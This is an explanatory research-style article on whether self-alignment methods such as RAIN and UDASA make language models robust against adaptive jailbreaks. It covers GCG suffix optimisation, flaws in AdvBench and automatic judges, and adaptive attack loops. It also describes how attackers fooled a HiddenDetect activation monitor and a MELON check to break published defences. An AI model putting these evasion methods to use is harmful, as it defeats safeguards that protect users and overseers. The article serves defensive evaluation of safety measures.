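# Self-Alignment and Adversarial Robustness: Do the Gains Survive Adaptive Attacks?

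## Jailbreaks, self-alignment and the kinds of attack test

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developers trained it to refuse. Defences against jailbreaks commonly train the model on examples of attacks or put filters around it. Self-alignment, a separate line of research, tries to make a model safer or more helpful using signals mainly from the model itself and from automatic scorers, rather than from human labels.

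Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, had a model judge its own text while generating it. Sun, Zhang and Zeng (2025), in *An Uncertainty-Driven Adaptive Self-Alignment Framework for Large Language Models*, retrained a model on its own answers after ranking them with automatic scores, a method they call UDASA. Neither group designed its self-alignment method as a defence or trained on attacks, but both measured fewer successful jailbreaks with the method than without it on the same models. Li and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not claim robustness against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Whether the gains would survive such attacks depends on what each method changes in the model and on what the tests measured.

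### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Nothing at that stage reliably makes it decline a harmful request. Developers add refusal afterwards, most simply by supervised fine-tuning: they collect prompts together with the answers they want, include some harmful prompts paired with refusals, and adjust the model's weights so that the wanted answers become more probable. In the notation of *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training minimises the average over the data of

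−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, y is the wanted answer, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer given everything before it. A few refusals go a long way. Citing earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, the paper puts the share of refusal pairs that often suffices at about 5%, enough for safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

Other methods start from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to give answers that the second model rates highly. Preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the chat model's probability of giving the better answer relative to the worse one.

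*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that the training method affects how a model computes refusal internally. It compared supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on chains of reasoning that justify the safety decision, and a form of preference optimisation, on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. None of the methods achieved all three of the study's goals at once: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general capability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits.

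Another weakness of refusal training is that it teaches models mainly when to refuse and little about what makes an output unsafe, according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which describes the safety training OpenAI used in GPT-5. A model trained this way may therefore comply when a prompt does not clearly show bad intent. OpenAI's alternative trains the model to give safe answers rather than to sort requests into those it should answer and those it should refuse.

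Jailbreaks exploit gaps of this sort. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, gives two explanations for why manual jailbreaks work. First, the model's objectives can conflict because it has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse, and an attacker can phrase a request so that it complies. Second, the model can understand many inputs that its safety training didn't cover, such as text in rare languages or unusual encodings. In a prompt injection, by contrast, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. Research on the two overlaps heavily, and some of the best evidence about testing comes from work on prompt injection.

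### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, according to a judge. The tester applies the attack to each request, sends the result to the model and has the judge mark the outcome as a success or a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for certain phrases, or another language model.

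That is a share of requests, which can be much higher than the share of attempts that succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of K independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) work this through for a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported an ASR of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, the gradient-based algorithm also used in the RAIN and UDASA tests. But their method drew 392 answers per request and kept the one that looked most harmful, while GCG got a single answer. With 392 independent attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

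Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. They sent each request fifty times with very random sampling, and for 83% of the requests at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that some of the 160 requests were not harmful. Of ten meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity, only one clearly did.

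Errors by the judge distort the figure too. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Then the expected measurement is

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Suppose two models each give in to half the attacks, and a judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge's true and false positive rates are 90% and 30% on the first model, the measured attack success rate averages 60%. If they are 76% and 16% on the second, it averages 46%, and the second model wrongly looks safer. A self-alignment method that changes the style or length of a model's answers could therefore change the judge's errors, and with them the measured attack success rate, without changing how often the model gives harmful help.

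### Levels of access

An ASR also depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) splits the black-box setting in two, according to whether the attacker receives token probabilities or only the finished text. Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box, such as those where the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights.

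An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without access to the target model. The attacker optimises an input on other models and then reuses it on the target, which often works because models share weaknesses. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers can therefore use models with public weights to develop attacks on closed ones.

Some attacks don't need gradients. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a common approach in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. The resulting prompts read like ordinary conversation, whereas gradient search tends to produce gibberish.

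### New weights or a wrapper

UDASA changes the model's weights during training, and the model then generates answers in the usual way. RAIN works at inference time instead. It leaves the weights unchanged and wraps the model in a procedure that runs every time the model answers.

Some training-time methods repeat the process in rounds, which is called self-improvement. In each round, the model trains on data or rewards that it produced itself, starting from the result of the previous round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies the simplest version, in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model assigns to it. Training then shifts probability towards answers the model already favoured. More often, the model acts as an explicit judge. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes one set-up in which the model writes an answer,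 grades it from 0 to 5 against a rubric, and trains on the graded examples, and another in which it writes a draft and then an improved version. Neither procedure includes attacks on the model.

Adversarial training does include an attacker. Developers generate attacks during training and teach the model the right response to each. In its ideal form, the procedure looks for weights θ that minimise the average of

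max over attacks a in A of loss(θ; a(x), y)

where A is some set of permitted attacks, a(x) is the request x after the attack has altered it, and y is the response the developer wants. The maximum is the expensive part, since someone has to search for strong attacks again whenever the weights change. Many developers save the effort by training on a fixed collection of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that this fails to generalise, and that in work on image classifiers only attacks optimised inside the training loop gave meaningful robustness, and then only against the set of attacks in the loop. Methods like UDASA have no inner maximum at all. Any robustness they gain is a by-product of learning something else, which is possible but gives no particular reason to expect protection against an attacker who searches.

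### Three kinds of test

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay fixed attack prompts that somebody wrote or optimised earlier, usually against other models. A tester can go further with a generic optimised attack, which runs a standard algorithm such as GCG afresh on the target model without adapting the algorithm to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works, designs the attack to defeat it, and optimises against the whole system, including any filters and checks.

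Published papers use "static" loosely for both fixed prompts and generic attacks. Li and colleagues call their GCG test static, even though the fixed algorithm, in its white-box form, computed a new suffix for every model and every request. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) uses "static" for attacks that are fixed templates.

That paper also illustrates how much the choice of test can matter. For each defence in a group of prompt-injection defences, it recorded the highest ASR achieved by any static attack and by any adaptive attack, then averaged each figure across the group. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average was 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks reached an ASR of up to 50% against some of the defences that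 looked strongest in the static test. The averages cover a particular group of defences, so the gap for a self-alignment method could be different.

### What a gradient attack covers

How far a generic attack falls short of an adaptive one depends on where the defence sits.

If a defence consists entirely of retrained weights, a generic white-box gradient attack on those weights already covers all of it, because the tester computes gradients through the function that produces the answers and there is no hidden component to learn about. The attack may still be weak. The tester may have stopped it too early, or its objective may suit the retrained model badly, and Nasr and colleagues regard current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable in general. An adaptive attacker can address these problems by searching longer, changing the objective or using a method without gradients. Replaying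 a suffix that was optimised on the model before retraining, or on a different model, is a different kind of test because the suffix was not optimised against the retrained weights.

GCG looks for a suffix that makes the bare model likely to begin its answer with words of compliance. If a wrapper then scores the text, discards it and tries another continuation, the gradient does not account for those steps. A fall in ASR could mean that the wrapper stops harmful answers in general, but it could equally mean that the attack was aimed at only part of the system. To tell these apart, an attacker has to optimise against the wrapper's checks as well. Gradients do not pass directly through sampling and discrete choices, so if the wrapper uses them, the attacker may need a search that works from the system's outputs.

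Detectors are a clear example because the part missing from the attack objective is easy to add. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tests HiddenDetect, a detector that monitors a model's internal activations for signs of a harmful request. The attack used the GCG objective with an added term for the signal that HiddenDetect measures, so the search looked for inputs that would both obtain a harmful answer and appear benign to the detector. The detection rate fell to near zero. Attacks both succeeded and escaped detection 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna, an open chat model. The result does not carry over directly to RAIN's self-evaluation, which is not a detector of this type, but it shows that a component outside the original objective may offer little resistance once an attacker includes it.

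### Robustness against the best attacker

A system is genuinely robust if the maximum attack success rate (ASR) is low across all attacks within a stated budget and level of access. Testing one attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum, ignoring sampling noise and the judge's mistakes. One successful attack can therefore refute a claim of robustness, but a failed attack supports the claim only to the extent that it was a serious attempt. This is why Nasr and colleagues want people who propose a defence to try as hard as they can to break it.

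A claim of robustness has to state the attacker's budget, because otherwise the standard can't be met. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. The budget may be a number of attempts, an amount of computation or hours of expert work. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set a high budget, and do not consider a defence secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day.

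Tests with smaller attack budgets still help show how much effort an attack takes. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies measured effort as the time needed to find a jailbreak that works across many harmful requests. For some models, that time rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although the testers eventually broke every system they tried.

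## What AdvBench and a fixed attack measure

The tests of RAIN and UDASA ran GCG on requests from AdvBench, so their results depend on what that attack and benchmark can detect. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced both in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They wanted to show that an algorithm could make chat models comply with requests they normally refuse, which had previously taken human ingenuity. Adversarial benchmarks at the time covered narrower tasks, such as classifying a text's sentiment.

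### The requests and their target strings

AdvBench has two parts. The harmful strings are 500 texts averaging 16 tokens, and the attacker has to make the model output one of them exactly. The harmful behaviours are 500 instructions covering themes such as cybercrime, threats, discrimination and misinformation, and the attacker succeeds with any answer that attempts to comply. An ASR on AdvBench usually refers to the behaviours.

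A language model wrote most of AdvBench. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 strings and 50 behaviours by hand, then repeatedly showed five random examples to an uncensored version of the open model Vicuna and asked it for ten more. They chose content that most aligned models already refused to produce when asked directly, and were not trying to decide what a model should refuse.

For each behaviour, the attack also needs a target string, which is the opening of a compliant answer. It consists of "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. The attack tries only to make the model start its answer this way, because Zou and colleagues found that a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The restatement matters because a suffix aimed at the word "Sure" alone could succeed by making the model ignore the request and do something harmless instead.

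The 2023 paper counts an attack on a behaviour as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt at carrying it out, and notes that deciding this may take human judgement. Later studies often use a simpler rule, which they attribute to the same paper. They count an answer as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of common refusals. This rule is fast and gives the same result every time, but it doesn't check whether the model attempted the behaviour.

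### How GCG searches

GCG adds a suffix to the request and changes the suffix's tokens to make the target string more probable. If x is the request, s the suffix and t the target string, with tokens t₁ … t_H, the algorithm minimises the loss

L(s) = −log p(t | x, s) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

This has the same form as the loss in supervised fine-tuning, except that GCG changes the input and leaves the weights alone.

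Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only swap one for another rather than adjust it slightly, as with a pixel in an image. Testing every possible swap would take far too long, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate how much each swap would reduce the loss. In the standard settings, the suffix has 20 tokens, and GCG shortlists the 256 replacements with the best estimates at each position, which gives 5,120 candidate swaps. The estimates are rough, so GCG draws 512 of the candidates at random, runs the model on each to compute the true loss, and keeps the best one. It runs this whole procedure 500 times.

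The batch size, 512, is the number of candidates the algorithm tries at each step, and the number of steps limits how many improvements it can accumulate. Together they come to 256,000 loss evaluations for one suffix. The results also depend on how the algorithm chooses candidates. AutoPrompt, an older algorithm, used the same batch size and number of steps but tried replacements at only one position per step. It produced 25% of the harmful strings on Vicuna 7B and 3% on Llama 2 7B Chat, while GCG produced 88% and 57%. Most of Llama 2's apparent resistance to AutoPrompt therefore came from the weaker search.

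More optimisation steps can hurt an attacker who transfers a suffix to other models. When Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on several open models, its success on other models rose during the first half of the run and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models did not rise. The suffix seemed to overfit to the source models. A tester who replays old suffixes can therefore get a low ASR from a suffix that worked very well on its source models.

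### One suffix per request or one for all

The simplest version of GCG optimises a separate suffix for each request. The universal version looks for one suffix that works on many requests, by adding up their losses and gradients. It starts with one request and adds another whenever the current suffix works on all the requests so far. Zou and colleagues found this more effective than starting with all of them. With 25 requests, scoring a candidate swap can take up to 25 times as much computation, but the attacker can reuse the finished suffix on new requests with almost no further computation.

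On Llama 2, the universal suffix worked better than suffixes tailored to single requests, contrary to what one might expect. It succeeded on 84% of behaviours that had played no part in the search, while the tailored suffixes succeeded on 56%. Each sample had only 100 behaviours, but a gap of 28 percentage points is too large to put down to chance. On Vicuna the two versions did about equally well, with 98% for the universal suffix and 99% for the tailored ones. Anyone who had run only the single-request version would have concluded that Llama 2 resisted the attack nearly half the time, when another version of the same algorithm broke it on most requests of the same kind.

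The two versions overlap somewhat in practice. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a suffix that GCG finds for one request on one model often works on other requests and models. An attacker who makes many suffixes can try all of them on every request. A test leaves out this easy step if it tries each suffix only on the request it was made for.

### Repeated, narrow and conspicuous requests

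Many of the requests are alike because a model wrote them from a few examples. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) reports that 24 of the dataset's 520 behaviours, about 5%, ask how to make a bomb. Other requests are badly posed, such as one for a plan for an "eco-terrorism" attack that would damage the environment, which misunderstands the term. The near-duplicates give some topics more weight than others. They also make the effective sample smaller than 520, since a model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the other 23. Some later studies use a subset of 50 requests without the near-duplicates.

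AdvBench also contains few requests that require expertise. For *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,000 harmful requests in six scientific fields, including chemistry, biology and pharmacology, using terms from official lists of hazards. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 84.9% of them and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 complied with 8% of AdvBench behaviours when no attack was added. The rates are not directly comparable, because the models differ and Jiang and colleagues kept only requests that got a harmful answer from at least one of three smaller models. But they suggest that a model can learn to refuse the topics in AdvBench without learning to refuse dangerous requests in specialist language.

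The wording of the requests is another problem. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that an unusual number of the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark with a broader range of attacks, make a harmful purpose explicit. Real wrongdoers seldom ask for help to "commit identity theft". A model could refuse most such requests by reacting to a few alarming words. If a self-alignment method made a model more sensitive to those words, its ASR on AdvBench could fall while its response to harmful requests that avoid them stayed the same.

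### How much depends on the judge

Souly and colleagues measured how far automatic judges stray from human opinion. They applied 17 jailbreaks to four models and paid five people to rate how jailbroken the answers were, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then compared the median rating for each of 1,361 answers with the scores of nine automatic judges. The judge that matched refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.484 too high on average. Its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.394 with the human ranking, so the jailbreaks it scored highest tended to be those that people considered least effective.

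The main reason was that many jailbreaks make the model less capable. An answer in an obscure language or odd format may contain neither a refusal nor usable information. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce an attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported ASR of 43% against GPT-4, but they got mostly vacuous or incoherent text.

Their alternative, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 more precise requests and a judge that scores each answer as

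(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to between 0 and 1. If an answer does not refuse and the judge gives it 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the rescaled ratings are 0.25 and 0.5, and the answer scores 0.375. A search for refusal phrases would count the same answer as a complete success. StrongREJECT came much closer to the human ratings, with a bias of 0.012 and a rank correlation of 0.846. HarmBench's own classifier did about as well, with a bias of 0.013 and a correlation of 0.819.

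StrongREJECT measures a model's ability to answer harmful requests as well as its willingness. This is useful for judging how much an attack helps a criminal, but it makes defences harder to evaluate, because a training method that damaged a model's knowledge would lower the score even if the model became no more likely to refuse.

The choice of judge changes the results for GCG. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on the 50 distinct AdvBench requests and scored the answers with three judges: a check for refusal phrases, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions. GCG produced one answer per request, so all three judges scored the same answers.

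| Attack and judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, refusal phrases | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| GCG, trained classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
| GCG, Qwen3-30B | 18% | 34% | 28% |
| No attack, refusal phrases | 0% | 30% | 8% |
| No attack, trained classifier | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| No attack, Qwen3-30B | 0% | 24% | 0% |

GCG raised the ASR on Vicuna by 60 percentage points over the plain requests when responses were judged by refusal phrases, but by only 10 when Qwen3-30B was the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps, half the usual number, and their ASR for Llama 2 was lower than Zou and colleagues' figures under every judge. Across the two papers, GCG's success rate on AdvBench with Llama 2 7B ranges from 4% to 88%, depending on the number of steps, the version of the algorithm, the requests and the judge.

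Judges' results can differ even more on other attacks. Across the three models, translating requests into languages with little training data had an ASR of 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers that the classifier's selection step had picked for Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. No judge was the strictest on every attack. An attack based on fictional scenes had an ASR of 0% by the classifier and 37.3% by Qwen3-30B. Nobody had labelled these answers by hand, so the results don't show which judge was right.

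The refusal-phrase rule can also miss successful attacks, because it counts any answer containing a listed apology as a refusal, even if the model then gives the harmful information. It also counts a refusal in unusual words as compliance. A comparison before and after self-alignment therefore needs a judge that assesses the whole answer.

Language-model judges make mistakes of their own. In *SoK*, a survey and large benchmark of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels and found that the judges often erred by relying on superficial signs such as the word "sure". GCG searches for inputs that make an answer begin with that word, so a judge that relies on it will tend to overstate the attack's success. The best judge in the comparison, a group of models that assess an answer from several angles, gave an overall ASR within 0.34 percentage points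 of the human figure. LlamaGuard, a single model trained to classify unsafe content, was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster. Even a small gap can hide mistakes, because false successes and missed successes cancel out in the overall ASR.

### Whether models have learned the test

AdvBench has been public since 2023, and developers may have trained on its requests, deliberately or by collecting web pages that quote them. *GuardVal* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) argues that such overlap creates "false safety", in which a model does well only because it recognises the questions, but the paper does not measure the effect.

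Xu and colleagues found that attacks on HarmBench succeeded much less often against some recent models than against older ones, and tested whether this was because the recent models had seen HarmBench during training. They wrote new harmful goals, removed any that resembled HarmBench's in wording or meaning, and ran the same 13 attacks on both sets. On HarmBench, the average attack success rate was 60.0% for two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and 19.8% for two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference of 40.2 percentage points. On the new goals, the difference was 36.0 points. If the newer models had only memorised the benchmark, most of their advantage should have disappeared.

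Some attack success rates changed much more than the averages did. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, succeeded against o1-mini on 53% of the HarmBench goals and 76% of the new ones, and against Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.5% and 50%. Under this attack, the newer models looked considerably safer on the familiar benchmark than on the new goals. The older models' rates changed little, with one falling slightly and the other rising by six points, which is some evidence against the new goals simply being easier to attack this way.

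In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the two older models on HarmBench to see how much exposure would help. The average ASR fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and by almost as much, 26.1 points, on the new goals, which the models had not seen. Even so, the trained models' average on HarmBench was 32.1%, still well above the newer models' 19.8%. The figure for the new goals should be treated with caution, because the published results for the trained Qwen model on those goals exactly match the trained Mistral model's results on HarmBench for all 13 attacks, which looks like a copying error.

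Xu and colleagues conclude that leakage does not explain most of the recent gains, which they credit to better training data, several stages of alignment and adversarial testing. Their first experiment supports the claim about leakage for the two newer models, but it does not isolate the causes of the improvement. Not every recent model improved, either. Attacks on DeepSeek-v3 and a large Qwen3 model still had average success rates above 60%. AdvBench is also older than HarmBench, so it has had more time to leak into training data.

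An evaluation of a self-alignment method compares a model with and without the method, so anything the base model had already learned about AdvBench affects both versions. Prior exposure could still distort the result if the self-alignment data contained AdvBench requests or close paraphrases, because then only the self-aligned model would have been trained on them.

### Zero successes in a small sample

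Even with good requests and a perfect judge, a low count leaves uncertainty. Suppose a tester makes 100 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the probability of that outcome would be (1 − p)^100. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts, so it is 5.8% with 50 attempts and 0.6% with 520. Near-duplicate requests make the true bound looser because they are not independent attempts.

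Three per cent sounds small, but an attacker can try again. With a chance of just 1% per attempt, the probability of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.951

or about 95%. A tester who made only 100 attempts against the same model would see no success at all 37% of the time. The same weakness can thus pass a respectable test and yield to an attacker with an afternoon and a script.

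### Repeated attempts that are not independent

Real requests vary in difficulty. If half the requests in a benchmark have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 1%, but the ASR after 300 attempts per request is about 50%, compared with 95% if every request had a 1% chance. In general, for a given average chance per attempt, variation between requests lowers the share that eventually succeed. Because of this variation, a benchmark average is also a poor guide to the requests most likely to succeed, which an attacker will find first.

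Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, modelled this variation with experiments on AdvBench. The attack made up to 100 randomly altered versions of each request and sampled 300 answers to each version. In the model, the chance that an answer is harmful is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

where α is a resistance that belongs to the request, η is a further barrier that differs from version to version, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Five numbers describe how α and η vary for a given language model. Fitted to runs with at most 100 versions per request, they predicted the success rates at 10,000 versions.

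Answers to the same version share the same η, so they tend to succeed or fail together. A tester therefore learns less from a hundred answers to one version than from one answer to each of a hundred versions. Biroli also found that, contrary to earlier work, the failure rate does not follow a fixed power law as attempts increase, so a curve fitted to a short test can give wrong predictions for a longer one.

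This model covers only attempts that don't use the results of earlier ones, so Biroli excludes GCG and other iterative attacks, where each step builds on the last. The 500 steps of a GCG run are a single attempt, and the formula for independent attempts doesn't describe how the chance of success grows with the number of steps. An attacker who learns from failures may do much better than the formula predicts.

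Nguyen and colleagues show that sending the same request many times can give a very different ASR from sending it once. When they sent Llama 2 the 50 plain requests once each, the ASR was zero by every judge. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged, at the default temperature of a popular program for running open models. The ASR rose to 50% as judged by Qwen3-30B and to 100% as judged by refusal phrases. If all requests were equally hard, a 0.7% chance of success per answer would produce the 50%, and a test with one answer to each of the 50 requests would usually find no successes.

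Drawing many answers also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one of 100 answers for about 63% of requests, even if the model never gives harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the repeated answers, so judge errors may account for part of the increase. Researchers therefore need to check the judge on the whole procedure of drawing many answers and keeping the most harmful, as well as on single answers.

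### What a low score rules out

A high ASR, confirmed by a reliable judge, proves that a model is vulnerable, while a low one shows only that the tested attacks rarely succeed within the budget the tester gave them. In the results of Xu and colleagues, two models look nearly immune to one attack but are vulnerable to another. On o1-mini, an attack that adapts its prompts using the model's token probabilities had an ASR of 0%, but one that rewrites requests and nests them inside other tasks reached 68.5%. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an attack that mutates ready-made templates reached 1%, and the nesting attack reached 79.5%.

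Zou and colleagues found the same in 2023. Their transferred suffixes worked on most behaviours against GPT-3.5 but failed on some. One of the team then spent at most 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and the success rate rose to nearly 100%. The wording of those requests had caused the failures.

### What the suite is still good for

AdvBench with GCG can still find serious weaknesses with few resources. A developer can also use it as a regression test by running the same requests and attack after every change to a model. A sudden rise in ASR shows that the change damaged the model's refusals. It matters little for this purpose that the requests are artificial, as long as they stay the same and the developer does not train on them.

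The suite can also support comparisons if the conditions are equal. Unequal numbers of answers distorted the comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, and Nguyen and colleagues give another example with two attacks on Vicuna. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one based on a fictional scene by 32 percentage points. After they limited both attacks to five answers per request, which also meant cutting the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. A fair comparison of a model before and after self-alignment needs the same requests, sampling settings, number of answers and judge, and a fresh run of the attack on each version.

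The sample also has to be large enough to detect the difference. If an ASR falls from 20% to 15% on two independent sets of 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 5. Using the same requests for both models helps because the tester can see which ones changed from success to failure and which changed from failure to success.

An attack with the same settings can be weaker against one model than the other. GCG optimizes for a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is", and training can change how a model usually begins its answers. If the retrained model tends to start with a sentence of context, the search may have difficulty forcing that opening even when the model is no less willing to help. The ASR would then fall because the target string is a poor match for the retrained model. A tester can check for this by comparing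 the final loss on the two models and by trying target strings based on the retrained model's usual openings.

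## How adaptive attacks work and what they have done to published defences

An adaptive attacker can replace GCG's fixed opening or use a different attack altogether. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against twelve published defences. Most of the defences' developers had reported ASRs near zero, but the attacks fully or largely broke all twelve, most with an ASR above 90%.

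### The attack loop

The attacks by Nasr and colleagues all repeat four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each one on the target, selects the best, and updates the method of producing the next batch. GCG fits this pattern because it uses the gradient to propose token swaps and the loss to score them. To make the loop adaptive, the attacker runs the candidates through the whole defended system and chooses a score that reflects progress against that particular defence. For example, when they attacked systems with a filter, they fed the filter's confidence back into the search so that it could favour inputs that came close to passing the filter.

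They ran the loop in four versions that need different levels of access. The gradient version, GCG, requires the model's weights, and they used it on only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model without safety training writes the attacks. It sends a candidate to the defended system, receives the answer and a score, and revises the candidate, for five rounds. It runs 32 such sessions for each test case, and training then adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attack doesn't use the target's gradients, but it does need access to token probabilities, because the scores include the probability that the target assigns to a particular text. The attacking model also receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence.

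The search version needs only the target's finished output. It keeps a pool of past attempts, and at each step a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) reads a few of them with their results and writes eight new ones. Another model rates the outcomes from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues added these ratings because a record of only success or failure gives the search nothing to improve on until an attempt succeeds. They allowed 800 queries to the target for each case.

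The human version was an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote an attack, watched the system's reasoning and actions, and revised their text. They didn't know that some systems had a defence, so they adapted to how a system behaved rather than to its design.

### Results for the twelve defences

The defences belong to four families. Prompting defences add text to the model's input, for instance by repeating the user's request after any untrusted material. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks. Filters are separate classifiers that inspect the model's inputs or outputs. Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check, such as asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the suspect text, and treat failure as a sign of attack.

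The table gives the figures from the paper's main chart, which Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a series on his blog, transcribed.

| Family | Defence | Threat | ASR, static or weak attack | ASR, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Injection | 21% | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreak | 0% | 99% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 8% | 100% |
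| Training | StruQ | Injection | 62% | 100% |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | Injection | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Injection | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Injection | 0% | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Injection | 0% | 80% |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Injection | 0% | 89% |

Some rates in the first column differ from those the defences' developers published. Eight of the defences were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email while an attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. For seven of these, the rate matches Nasr and colleagues' own run of the benchmark's ready-made attack. For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%, and the rerun gave 5%. For Model Armor, the chart shows 0%, but the paper's detailed results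 give 28% on the same base model. The 80% for Data Sentinel is how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task, which was about as high as without the defence.

The detailed results also include GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, where the ready-made attack never succeeded but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A test using only fixed prompts would therefore have made the model look perfectly safe. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 49% on GPT-5 Mini and from 100% to 71% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the only filter that made much difference on both models, but with it Gemini completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%.

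As a group, human attackers succeeded more often than the search. In the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search ran only once per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

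### Using knowledge of the design

Attacks on MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if both runs lead to the same actions. The search reached an ASR of 76% on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about this check. When the attacking model was given a description of the method, it soon found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's actual request, and the ASR rose to 95%.

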